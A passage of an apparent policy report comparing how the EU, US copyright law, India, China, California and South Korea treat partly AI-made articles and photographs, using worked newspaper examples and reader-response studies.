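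### Both tests on the article and the photograph

The table applies the tests to each stage of example A and each edit in example B.

| Item | Must the provider mark it? | Must the newspaper label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article before any use of AI | No | No |
| Article after polishing | No | Probably not |
| Article after restructuring | Probably | Yes, unless the exemption for reviewed text applies |
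| Photograph without the van | Only if the removal changes the meaning | Only if the picture now falsely appears authentic or truthful |
| Photograph with a wider background | Probably not | Probably not |

The corrected grammar and tidied phrases in the polished article are almost exactly what the European Commission describes as exempt from marking. Whether the article needs a label is less certain, because Article 50(4) has no exception for standard editing. The article clearly concerns a matter of public interest, since one of the guidelines' examples is a summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, but it is unclear whether a few corrections make it "AI-manipulated". It would be odd if they did. However, the guidelines list a translation that a person has reviewed among the texts that need no label, which suggests that an unreviewed translation might need one even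 though it needs no mark. If so, a text that is exempt from marking may still need a label.

The restructured article goes beyond polishing, because the model changed both the structure and the style. The provider's best argument would be that the meaning has not changed, because every fact and quotation still comes from the reporter's notes. That argument is weaker under the definition of standard editing, which mentions structural changes and treats an effect on style as sufficient, than it would be if rewriting had to change style, structure and meaning together. Moving the vote to the top may also have changed the article's emphasis, if the reporter had opened with the residents' objections.

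The edited photograph needs no mark if the removed van was just a parked vehicle, because the picture still shows the same street and event. If it was a police van at a demonstration, removing it changes what the picture appears to record, so the provider would have to mark the result and the newspaper would have to label it as a deepfake.

Extending the background is more clearly exempt, because the guidelines list filling in pixels to change a picture's shape among the exempt edits, and a few more metres of pavement are unlikely to mislead anyone. The exemption would not apply if the software filled the new strips with a crowd, because readers might think that more people had attended. This could happen even if the editor asked only for a wider picture.

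### Why the test depends on meaning

A test based on meaning fits the rules' purpose of reducing deception and manipulation. It catches the swimming-pool article with the wrong annual cost, which a word count would miss.

The test also works across different media. One can reasonably ask whether an edited photograph or recording still shows the same event, whereas a percentage that was sensible for words would make little sense for pixels or seconds of sound. The test also does not need rewriting each time a company adds AI to another editing tool, because it depends on the effect of a change and not on the technology behind it.

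Exempting trivial edits keeps marks informative as well, since a mark for every corrected comma would reveal little about a text.

### Judging meaning automatically

This test is hard for the provider to apply because it must decide whether to mark a picture as soon as its system produces it, before anyone has published it and usually without knowing what it is for. The software in example B can recognise a van, but it may have no way to detect that the van's presence was the point of the story.

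The European Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment, but a provider whose system handles millions of requests must automate it. Language models are unreliable at this task. In Kaliutau's experiment, models approved many passages in which a small change had altered the meaning. A model that mistakenly changes a figure while correcting grammar may also miss the error when it checks its own work.

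Anthropic avoids the question by watermarking all text that supported Claude models generate. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that this marks even the grammar corrections that the law exempts, because a watermark in the model cannot distinguish writing a full draft from correcting a comma. The objection is partly right. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published the next day, explains that the watermark exists only in the words Claude chooses. Light proofreading may therefore leave too little of it to detect. A translation does carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word.

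The strength of the watermark therefore depends on how many words the model chose and how freely it could choose them, neither of which measures how much the meaning changed. A faithful translation gets a strong watermark even though it needs no mark. There is practically no watermark in the article with the wrong annual cost, which should be marked. The watermark is more useful for the restructured article, which probably needs a mark and should carry a clear one.

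The first kind of error, marking exempt content, does not break the law, because the exceptions only remove the duty to mark and the guidelines do not prohibit marking anyway. A cautious provider can therefore mark everything without assessing whether the AI changed the meaning, which makes the test less impractical than it first appears. But the mark then no longer shows whether the AI did something that legally requires one.

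Marking everything does not solve the problem of small changes with large effects. The provider of the model that changed the annual cost could argue that no existing technique can mark a single figure in text that people copy and paste, and that Article 50(2) requires only what is technically feasible. This defence is strong for plain text but weaker for files, because signed metadata can record that AI processed a file, however small the change.

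Image-editing software could also decide whether to mark a picture based on the tool used. It could leave pictures unmarked after removing dust spots and mark them whenever someone removes an object, which would follow the guidelines' examples fairly closely. This rule would always mark the photograph if the removed van belonged to the police, but it would also wrongly mark it if the van belonged to a plumber.

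A deployer is better placed than the provider to judge meaning. The newspaper knows what its report is about, can look at the original photograph and can ask the photographer whose van it was. It also has far fewer pictures to assess. For text, it will rarely need to make this judgement, because a proper review by an editor removes the duty to label an article even if a model wrote all of it.

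## Tests of human contribution: editorial review and authorship

Some legal tests depend on what a person did with AI material, not on how much the AI changed. The EU's exemption for reviewed text depends on whether someone checked the text and takes responsibility for it. US copyright depends on whether someone created the wording, the pictures or their arrangement. An editor who carefully checks an AI-written article and approves it unchanged can meet the EU's test but is not the article's author under US law.

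### What counts as a review

A publisher does not have to label AI text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption covers only text. If removing the van turns the photograph in example B into a deepfake, the newspaper has to label it, even if the picture editor examined it carefully.

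The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control is the power of a responsible editor to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and the editor has to use that power. Both include checking facts.

A grammar check does not count as editorial review because it does not examine the substance. An editor checking only grammar would miss a wrong figure for the swimming pool's annual cost. The Commission also rejects automated review, cursory approval and merely having an editorial policy. In one of its examples of inadequate review, a second AI system reviews and edits the articles, and a human editor then gives them a superficial grammar check.

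The exemption extends beyond the press. The Commission's examples include public safety warnings that an official approves before release and a listed company's sustainability reports that its compliance staff have reviewed. A self-published book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed does not qualify.

The definition does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who used the model, so a reporter who had a model draft her article could apparently review it herself. The Commission also does not specify how many facts the reviewer has to check.

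### AI changes after sign-off

If an AI system modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after the editor has approved it, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated or AI-manipulated. Any substantive change cancels the exemption, because the editor approved a different text. A second review would presumably restore the exemption.

This rule matters for publishers whose systems run AI at the last step, for example to shorten articles for a phone app or to add a summary above them. It also affects translations. A newspaper that publishes in five languages would probably need someone to review each of the four AI translations.

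It is unclear which late changes are substantive. Correcting a comma presumably does not count, but "reformulate" could cover rewording a single sentence. A publisher can avoid the problem by running its AI tools before the review.

### Editorial responsibility

Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including its review. The holder can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. Readers must be able to find the holder's name and contact details easily, for example in a website's legal information. The publisher may name a function, such as editor-in-chief, instead of a person.

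EU media law already defined editorial responsibility as effective control over which items a media service publishes and how it organises them. That definition applies whether or not national law makes whoever exercises that control liable. The AI Act's version is broader because it can apply to a research centre or public agency, but stricter because it requires legal responsibility. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the two definitions consistently.

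Neither human review nor responsibility for the content is enough by itself. A company can accept liability for a thousand articles that nobody has read, and a blogger can check every fact but remain anonymous, so that readers cannot find out who is responsible.

### Unlabelled text that still carries a mark

As a result, a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by a model without telling its readers. The provider's separate duty to mark the model's output has no exception for human review, so the article may still contain a watermark.

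A reader who ran a detector on the article might find a watermark but no label, and wrongly conclude that the newspaper had broken the law.

### How a regulator could check

The final Code of Practice calls for publishers to identify who holds editorial responsibility and to document their review arrangements, but, as Freshfields points out, it does not call for a record of each review. Logging the review of every article would be a lot of work for a newsroom, and notes on how an editor verified a claim could reveal a confidential source.

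But these documents give a regulator evidence only of how reviews are supposed to happen. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a policy alone does not show that anyone reviewed a particular article. The Commission says enforcement for companies that sign the Code will focus on whether they adhere to it. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way and can expect more requests for information.

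A regulator can still use staffing levels to judge whether editors could have checked everything a website publishes. Suppose a site publishes 400 AI-generated articles a day, each 600 words long, and employs two editors who work eight hours each. Together they have 960 minutes, or 2.4 minutes per article. Just reading an article at 240 words a minute takes 2.5 minutes, so they cannot be checking the facts in all of them.

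For a newspaper with more editors, the regulator could pick ten articles and ask which sources the editor used to confirm the main claims. It could also check any edit history in the publishing system to see whether AI changed the text after sign-off. Anyone may file a complaint, so a councillor who finds an invented quotation could prompt an inquiry. The quotation would not prove that nobody reviewed the article, since articles written and reviewed by people contain errors too. These methods should expose websites that do no real review, but they are much less likely to distinguish a careful review from a hurried one.

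### The argument from accountability

The exemption implies that accountability for a text matters more than its origin. The Commission does not set out the reasoning step by step, but it could run as follows:

1. The purpose of a label is to protect people from deception and manipulation.
2. An article deceives people through what it claims, implies or leaves out, whoever or whatever wrote it.
3. A competent reviewer will catch most such problems, in AI text as in human text.
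4. A publisher with legal responsibility has a reason to review properly, and readers know whom to hold to account.
5. Reviewed AI text is therefore about as safe as reviewed human text, which needs no label.

Ordinary publishing gives the argument some support. Newspapers have long printed unsigned editorials and ghostwritten articles, and readers rely on the newspaper to take responsibility for them.

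The third premise is the least certain. In Kaliutau's experiment, heavy rewording made it harder for language models to notice that a claim had changed, and human editors may have the same difficulty. Omissions are even harder to catch. An editor who has only the model's article about the council meeting cannot tell that it leaves out the residents' objections, but the reporter who was there can. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the publisher. A newspaper with a reputation and assets has more to lose from a false story than a new company set up to run a website.

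Another objection is that readers may care who wrote a text even if every claim in it is correct. Someone may subscribe to a newspaper to support its reporters, or read a columnist to learn how she thinks about the pool's closure. The purpose the Commission gives for the rules supports this objection to the first premise, because it includes helping people recognise AI content and make informed decisions, as well as preventing deception.

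Under the exemption, a columnist can adopt a model's text as her own opinion without anyone having to tell her readers. A defender of the exemption could compare her to a politician who reads out a speechwriter's words, but most people know that politicians have speechwriters, and they may not know that a columnist uses a model.

The rules for pictures also fit poorly with the argument that accountability is enough for an exemption. The AI-generated picture of a real handshake would need a label even if an editor had confirmed the event and the newspaper took responsibility. One possible defence is that people treat a photograph as a direct trace of an event and an article as somebody's account of it, so a photograph's origin is part of the information they take from it.

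The argument is convincing for a storm warning, where people need accurate information from an agency that is responsible for it, but less so for a personal column. The exemption covers both, although a newspaper may still choose to label the column.

### Human authorship in US copyright

Taking editorial responsibility for a work does not make someone its author. US copyright requires a human author and protects original expression, such as the wording of an article or the composition of a picture, but not facts or ideas. It applies as soon as someone creates the work, without registration.

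Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a later case, summarises the court's reasons. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow or children, which makes little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026), so the ruling stands. The ruling does not settle how much a person must contribute to a mixed work, because Thaler had attributed the picture to the machine.

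The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) deals with mixed works more directly. The Office received more than 10,000 comments before writing it, about half of them on this subject. It concluded that existing law was adequate and that using AI to assist human creativity does not affect protection. Copyright protects a person's original expression even if the work also contains AI-generated material, but it does not extend to purely AI-generated material or to expression over which a person had too little control.

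The Office also concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone did not provide enough control with the technology then generally available. Its reason, quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), was that prompts "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas". The conclusion could change if newer tools follow instructions more closely.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined "sufficient expressive elements". The Office decides case by case what is sufficient, with no set percentage, much as EU authorities have to decide which alterations are substantial.

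### A comic book with partial protection

Copyright law has an advantage over a label because it can protect some parts of a work and not others. *Zarya of the Dawn* is a comic book with text by a person and pictures by an AI system. Mills (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* that the Copyright Office granted copyright for the text and the arrangement but not for the images. Copying whole pages would risk infringing the copyright in both the text and the arrangement, but copying a single picture without the text probably would not.

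A work is easiest to divide when the human and AI parts are separate, as words and pictures usually are. The restructured swimming-pool article is much harder to divide because a single sentence may combine the reporter's wording with the model's.

### The duty to disclose and disclaim

A person who registers a work with the U.S. Copyright Office has to disclose if more than a trivial amount of it is AI-generated, and exclude that material from the claim. The same rule applies to public domain material and work by other authors. The Office says a brief description is enough. For example, an applicant whose work includes earlier material can claim "new artwork" and exclude "some preexisting material".

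The disclaimer matters because courts presume that a registered copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are correct, so an applicant who claimed the model's work could gain an unfair advantage in a lawsuit. If the applicant refuses to exclude the material, the Office refuses the registration. A court may also invalidate a registration later, as one did in 2023 when a claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material by someone else.

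This disclosure goes into a public register rather than on a label, so a person who reads the comic book may never see it. The Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it, so the disclosure also depends largely on their honesty. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025, and its brief from a year later puts the number of registered works created using AI in the thousands.

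### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

The main US case on how much human control is enough concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won first place in a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Jason Allen made it with Midjourney, an AI image generator. He applied to register it without mentioning AI, and the Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used it.

Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four pictures each time, so he would have had about 2,500 to choose from. He asked for variations on one, selected the result he liked best, corrected details in Photoshop and increased the resolution. The Office accepted that his edits added new creative work and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the underlying picture. He declined, and the Office refused to register the work.

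The dispute is over the underlying picture. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares using AI to using a camera. The comparison has some force, since a photographer doesn't decide where every leaf goes but still counts as the photograph's author. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) reports that Allen also argues the Office applied the wrong legal standard.

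The Office compares him to a customer who commissions a work. It relies on cases such as these:

- A woman described her company's needs to computer programmers but did not help write the code. The court held that she was not an author of the program.
- A builder gave a contractor a small sketch of the floor plan he wanted and later approved the finished drawings. He was not an author either.
- A man assembled maps and directed a printing firm in detail as it combined them. He could be an author because the printer only carried out his design.

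On this view, the person must have determined the expression, leaving only mechanical work to others. The Office argues that Midjourney does much more than mechanical work, because its training data and the random noise from which it starts each picture largely determine the details. On this reasoning, the 624 prompts count against Allen because, although they show effort, they also show that he could not get the picture he wanted by describing it.

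The camera comparison is weaker on this point because a photographer who moves two steps to the left can predict how the picture will change, whereas someone who adds a word to a prompt often cannot. But predictability is a matter of degree, and a good photograph can depend on luck. The Office's position would also be harder to defend for a tool that let the user place each object and adjust each colour.

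Under copyright law, the builder did not become the author of someone else's finished work by approving it, whereas under the EU's exemption an editor's approval after a proper check is enough to remove the need for a label.

Allen sued in September 2024, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. The law firm McBrayer reported that both sides had completed their written arguments and expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. Romano Law reported that the case was still pending in early July, and the legal news service Mealey's lists no ruling among its copyright stories from mid-September to 12 November.

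### Human contribution in South Korea and India

Other countries require different levels of human contribution. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026) reports that South Korea's largest music rights society, which in February 2025 banned songs made with any AI, now registers them and pays royalties if a person played a substantial part in writing, composing or arranging the song. Applicants must name the AI tools they used and certify that the information is accurate. Songs made entirely by AI from simple prompts remain ineligible.

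The US had refused to register the picture by Thaler's AI system. India's Copyright Office also rejected it, because a machine cannot be an author, but found the picture original enough. Its test was whether a person had chosen the inputs and set up and started "a non-trivial generative process". Allen's 624 prompts might well pass that test.

### The swimming-pool article under both tests

Suppose the newspaper publishes the article in the EU and registers it in the US. The table adds two variations to the polished and restructured versions from example A. In one, a model writes the whole article from the council's agenda. In the other, the newspaper's website adds an AI summary to the reporter's draft after the editor has approved the draft. "Checked" means that an editor has examined the substance and the newspaper holds editorial responsibility.

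| Version of the article | Label needed in the EU? | What US copyright protects |
|---|---|---|
| Polished, then checked | No | Probably the whole article |
| Restructured, then checked | No | The reporter's expression that is still recognisable |
| Checked, then restructured | Yes | The reporter's expression that is still recognisable |
| Written by a model, then checked | No | Nothing, unless the editor adds original expression |
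| Reporter's draft checked, then an AI summary added | Yes, at least for the summary | The reporter's draft but not the summary |

An article written by a model and checked by an editor passes the EU's test of editorial review but fails the US test of authorship. Even if the editor spent an hour confirming every figure, that work created none of the wording, so other newspapers could copy the text without infringing copyright in the US.

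The result is reversed for the reporter's draft with the AI summary. She is clearly the author of her 600 words, and the newspaper could register them after disclaiming the summary. But nobody reviewed the summary, so the exemption does not cover it.

In the restructured version, copyright protects only the wording or structure of hers that is still recognisable, which could be a few phrases or several paragraphs. The facts she gathered are unprotected, the quotations are other people's words, and the model chose the order and rewrote most of the sentences. Her request to restructure the article does not make the new arrangement hers, because the Office regards the request as an instruction rather than expression. Her original draft keeps its full protection.

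The order of events matters only in the EU. If the editor checks the article before the restructuring instead of afterwards, the duty to label it applies again, but the copyright position stays the same. A label would not change that position either. The European Commission says that labelling a deepfake does not affect whether copyright protects it, and the same reasoning should apply to text.

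## How labelling laws outside the European Union treat partly AI-made content

The newspaper's duties change again when the article and photograph reach readers outside the EU. India, China, California and South Korea all had labelling rules in force by December 2026, and none sets a percentage of AI content above which an item needs a label. India's rules start with a broad definition and then list exclusions. China's sort items by the evidence that AI was involved. California's apply only to certain media and large companies, and South Korea's are strictest for output that looks or sounds real.

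### A broad definition with exclusions

India regulates "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government portal, defines this as sound, pictures or video created or altered using a computer so that the result appears real, authentic or true. The result must also show a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one.

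The government's draft of October 2025 was much broader. It covered any information, including text, that a computer had created or modified and that reasonably appeared authentic. The label had to fill 10% of a picture. WITNESS (2025) objected that the draft would cover AI-assisted editing, captioning and translation, which small media outlets rely on, and that cautious platforms might remove lawful material.

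The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, dropped the 10% requirement. They also leave out AI-generated text, although Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* points out that platforms' older duties still apply to unlawful text. Three kinds of work on sound and pictures are excluded as well:

- routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it does not "materially alter, distort, or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning" of the original
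- routine or good-faith preparation of documents, presentations, and teaching or research material with illustrative or hypothetical content, unless the result is a false document or record
- the use of software only to improve such things as accessibility, clarity or translation, without changing any material part of the original

The reference site *IT Act & Rules* lists cropping, brightness correction and blurring faces or number plates among the edits that do not count, but an AI-generated picture of a person at an event that never happened does.

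The first exclusion resembles the EU's exceptions for standard editing and insubstantial alterations, but it also refers to the editor's good faith. This probably makes little difference. If removing a van changes what a picture means, the editor loses the exclusion even if they honestly believe the van is irrelevant. An edit that only corrects the brightness can still qualify as "routine" even if the editor has bad motives.

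The definition is a bigger obstacle to labelling example B. If the photograph shows an empty street outside the swimming pool, it may not depict a person or an event, so the missing van would not matter. A photograph of a demonstration does depict an event, and removing a police van from it could materially change its meaning.

The duties fall on intermediaries, a legal category that includes social networks and other online services. An intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic content must label the result prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the upload if it is synthetic. A network that breaks the rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

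It is less clear whether the company behind an AI model is an intermediary. The government told Parliament in July that this depends on what the service does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a news agency report. If an editing program is not an intermediary, its provider has no labelling duty under these rules, and the photograph may not be checked until the newspaper uploads it to a social network.

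The rules may become stricter. In April 2026 the government proposed that labels stay visible for the whole duration of the content, so a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough, ThePrint reported. This change does not appear to have become law by early December. In August, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), the government was considering separately adopting another part of the package, which would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories and guidelines.

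In October another ministry urged private television channels to limit AI tools to an "assistive capacity", according to The Indian Awaaz's *I&B Ministry Advises TV Channels to Exercise Caution in AI Use* (2026). The phrase leaves unclear how much help counts as assistance. In November a similar advisory asked news sites and streaming services to take greater care in nine areas, including AI-generated content (Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026)).

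### Grading the evidence

China's rules cover text as well as images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025. The measures require an explicit label that users can clearly perceive and an implicit label, which this report calls a mark, in the file's data.

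In China, an AI service must put an implicit label in the metadata of the files it generates. Whether it must also add an explicit label depends on an older regulation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (provisions on "deep synthesis", 2022). Article 17 requires explicit labels from several kinds of service if their output could confuse or mislead the public. These include services that imitate a person in writing or editing text, services that swap faces, and any other service that can generate or "significantly alter" information. Unlike the EU's substantial alteration, the last phrase describes what a service can do, not what it did to a particular item, so a chatbot that can rewrite a whole article falls under it even when it only corrects commas.

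A service can provide a copy without the explicit label if the user asks for one and the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling it. The service must keep a record for at least six months. Anyone who then publishes the content on a platform has to declare that it is AI-generated.

Platforms check what users upload and attach one of three notices:

| What the platform finds | Notice beside the item |
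|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that the content is AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but an explicit label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

The wording of these notices depends on the strength of the evidence that AI was used, not on how much of the content AI produced. If the reporter uploads the polished swimming-pool article as a file that still contains the model's metadata, the platform must use the firmest notice, although the model changed very little. If someone has a model write a whole article, pastes the text into a post and declares nothing, the platform can at most label it "suspected". A reader who took "suspected" to mean "slightly AI-generated" would wrongly conclude that AI contributed less to the second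 article than to the first.

A user's declaration leads to a weaker notice than metadata does, perhaps partly because users can be mistaken or joke about how they made something, whereas an AI service writes its metadata automatically. But people can also forge metadata. The Measures prohibit this, though the prohibition helps only if someone detects the forgery.

The third notice depends on detectors, which sometimes mistake polished human writing for AI output. Even a detector that wrongly flagged one human post in 1,000 would put false notices on 50,000 of every 50 million human posts. The label "suspected" at least conveys this uncertainty better than "AI-generated" would, and it does less harm to a writer if the detector is wrong.

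The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory national standard, regulates the form of the labels. For example, the letters on a picture must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, which means at least 30 pixels on a banner 600 pixels high. In a text, the label can go at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. These rules do not require the publisher to show which parts came from AI.

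### Limits by medium and company size

An early version of the California Legislature's *CA SB942* would have let people check how far text, images, video or audio was "created, in whole or in part," by AI. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), does not cover text, though a separate California law on training data does. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis of a later amendment, stresses that recordings and photographs can be powerful evidence of the truth. That is a reason to treat them differently from articles.

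The law applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in California. An editing program with 900,000 monthly users could remove a van from a picture without having to mark the result, while one with 1.1 million would have to comply for an identical picture.

How much editing the law covers is harder to work out, because its wording varies:

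- Companies must offer a free tool for checking whether their system "created or altered" an item.
- They must offer users the option of a visible disclosure on content that the system created or altered.
- They must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated content "created by" the system.
- The hidden disclosure must include the name of the system that created or altered the content.

The law does not define "altered". Read literally, the word covers a small colour correction as well as a face swap. The third duty seems to cover only content the system created, and removing a van from a camera photograph arguably alters the picture without creating it. But the hidden disclosure must name the system that altered an item, which suggests that altered items need a disclosure too. A cautious company would therefore add the hidden disclosure to example B.

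The visible disclosure is optional for the user, so the newspaper could leave it off the photograph. If the newspaper included the disclosure, the law would require the wording to identify the content as AI-generated, which describes a fully generated picture better than a camera photograph with one van removed.

These duties began on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an amendment, had postponed them from January and added duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, social networks and other platforms with more than two million monthly users must tell people when provenance data shows that AI generated or "substantially altered" an item. Where technically feasible, they must also not knowingly strip that data. This could preserve the edit history when somebody posts the banner in example B. From 2028, makers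 of new cameras must offer hidden disclosures and switch them on by default, so that a record can start with the original photograph.

The amendment does not define "substantially altered" either. Violations can cost $5,000 each, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*.

### Duties tied to realism

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. The law firm Shin & Kim divides the transparency rules in Article 31 into three duties. A company must tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI, and it must label the output as AI-generated. If the output is sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality, the company must also make clear to whoever sees or hears it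 that AI generated it.

Realism is a reasonable test for fully generated video, since viewers don't mistake a cartoon for real footage. It works less well for edited photographs, which look real because most of each picture is real. A photograph from which an AI tool has removed one van will usually be more convincing than a street scene generated entirely by a model. But a photograph with slightly brighter colours is just as hard to distinguish from reality, so the test cannot separate harmless edits from misleading ones. India's definition also depends on realism, but it separates the two through its exclusion for routine editing. Article 31 has no such exclusion, so it is unclear whether an edited photograph counts as something AI "generated".

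The ministry responsible for the Act released revised guidelines on 27 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations*. Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* reports that the guidelines allow more flexible labelling for output that stays inside a service than for output that users download or share. Deepfakes must carry a label that people can recognise, according to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled*.

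The guidelines also confirm that the duties apply to the companies that offer AI services, not to the people who use them. A newspaper that edits its pictures with someone else's program is probably a user. In example A, the reporter would see a notice in the chatbot's window, but the notice would not be copied with the text, and the Act would not require the newspaper to add a new one. In example B, the program might have to add a visible notice to the exported photograph, but the Act does not require the newspaper to keep it.

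Fines can reach 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the South Korean government has deferred them for at least a year, as Park (2026) reports. A company that failed to label its output in December 2026 would therefore break the law but not be fined. The US International Trade Administration still expects transparency to be the most immediate compliance issue for foreign AI companies there.

### The article and the photograph in five places

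Suppose the newspaper posts all its items on a large social network that operates everywhere. The table shows whether the law requires a label that readers can see, and includes the EU for comparison. It assumes that the newspaper makes the required declarations and that an editor has reviewed both versions of the article.

| Place | Article after polishing | Article after restructuring | Photograph without the van |
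|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | No | Only if it shows a person or event and the removal changes the meaning |
| China | Unclear, since corrections have no exception | Yes, probably "may be AI-generated" | Yes, and the firmest notice if the metadata survives |
| California | No | No | No, but from 2027 the network must disclose provenance data showing a substantial alteration |
| South Korea | No duty for the newspaper | No duty for the newspaper | No duty for the newspaper, but perhaps for the program's provider |
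| EU | No | No | Only if it is a deepfake |

The restructured article needs a label only in China. India and California exempt it because it is text, South Korea because the newspaper is only a user, and the EU because an editor has taken responsibility for it. If nobody had reviewed it, the EU would be the only other place to require a label.

More of these laws could require disclosure if the newspaper published a recording of the article in a lifelike AI voice. California's law covers audio, so a large provider would have to put a hidden disclosure in the recording. South Korea's law would require the voice service to give clear notice. In India, the recording could count as synthetic if listeners took the voice for a real person's, although the newspaper might argue that it only makes the article more accessible. The EU's exemption for reviewed text would not apply to the recording, which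 might count as a deepfake.

### What a publisher working across borders has to do

A newspaper could put the same label on every item that needs one anywhere. This is simple, but Chinese rules would determine what readers in Delhi and Paris see, and the restructured article would carry a label in four places that do not require one. The wording is also a problem, because the EU offers an icon for modified content, while California's visible disclosure must identify the photograph as AI-generated.

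The alternative is to publish different versions in different places. This follows each law more closely, but it works badly once people share the items. A reader in Shanghai may see a screenshot of the unlabelled European version, and a reader in Paris may see the Chinese notice and wonder why the newspaper's own website has none.

In either case, most of the work takes place before publication:

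1. Keep the original text or photograph and a record of what AI changed, because the questions about meaning in India and the EU require a comparison.
2. Have an editor review the final text if it will appear in the EU without a label.
3. For each picture or recording, decide whether it shows a person or event and whether the edit changes what people would understand from it.
4. Leave the metadata in the file, unless it could endanger the photographer or somebody in the picture.
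5. Answer each platform's question about AI by that country's definition. For the restructured article, the truthful answer is "no" in India and "yes" in China.

A large publisher can build these steps into its publishing system, but a small one will probably choose the strictest label or avoid using AI tools for foreign editions, even to correct grammar.

### Too many labels or too few

A rule that requires a label for every use of AI can make the important labels hard to notice. In a hypothetical month, a newspaper publishes 900 articles and 100 pictures. AI made harmless corrections to 600 of the articles and 60 of the pictures, and it materially changed another 40 articles and 10 pictures. The rule would require labels on 710 items, but only 50 of those labels, or 7%, would indicate a material change. If the rule covered only materially changed pictures, all 10 labels would be useful,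 but the 40 materially changed articles would have none.

A rule that covered every material change in any medium would in theory be better than both, since it would produce exactly 50 labels. However, someone would have to examine all 710 items to find the 50 that need labels. Lawmakers avoid most of this work by leaving out text, because 640 of the items are articles.

For pictures, India's final rules are better balanced than its draft. They exempt the harmless corrections that worried WITNESS but still cover a doctored photograph of a demonstration. Their main weakness is that they only cover pictures that show a person or event, although a doctored picture of an undamaged bridge can mislead people as badly as one of a crowd. California's law covers all images, but it lets the user decide whether to add a visible disclosure, and somebody who wants to deceive people will not add one.

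Exempting text from labelling is easier to defend on practical grounds than on principle. Words lose their metadata when people copy them, and other laws already deal with defamation and fraud. But a false figure in an article can mislead as many people as an edited photograph. Of the four sets of rules outside the EU, only China's might lead to a notice on the swimming-pool article with the wrong annual cost. Readers would see the same notice on an article with 20 harmless corrections.

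## What labels do to readers and to the people who must apply them

When a distorted article and a lightly corrected one carry the same notice, readers have to guess how much AI did. Experiments suggest they often overestimate it. Publishers and authors who expect this have a reason to disclose less than the rules call for, and counts in newspapers and journals suggest that most disclose nothing.

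### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Altay and Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, ran early experiments on news headlines. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* reports that participants found headlines labelled "AI-generated" less credible and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". The researchers also gave participants different definitions of "AI-generated", from slight to complete AI involvement, and concluded that people who see the label without a definition assume AI wrote the whole article unsupervised.

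That assumption would be wrong for the restructured swimming-pool article. A milder label helps somewhat. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment with 415 participants, in which people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

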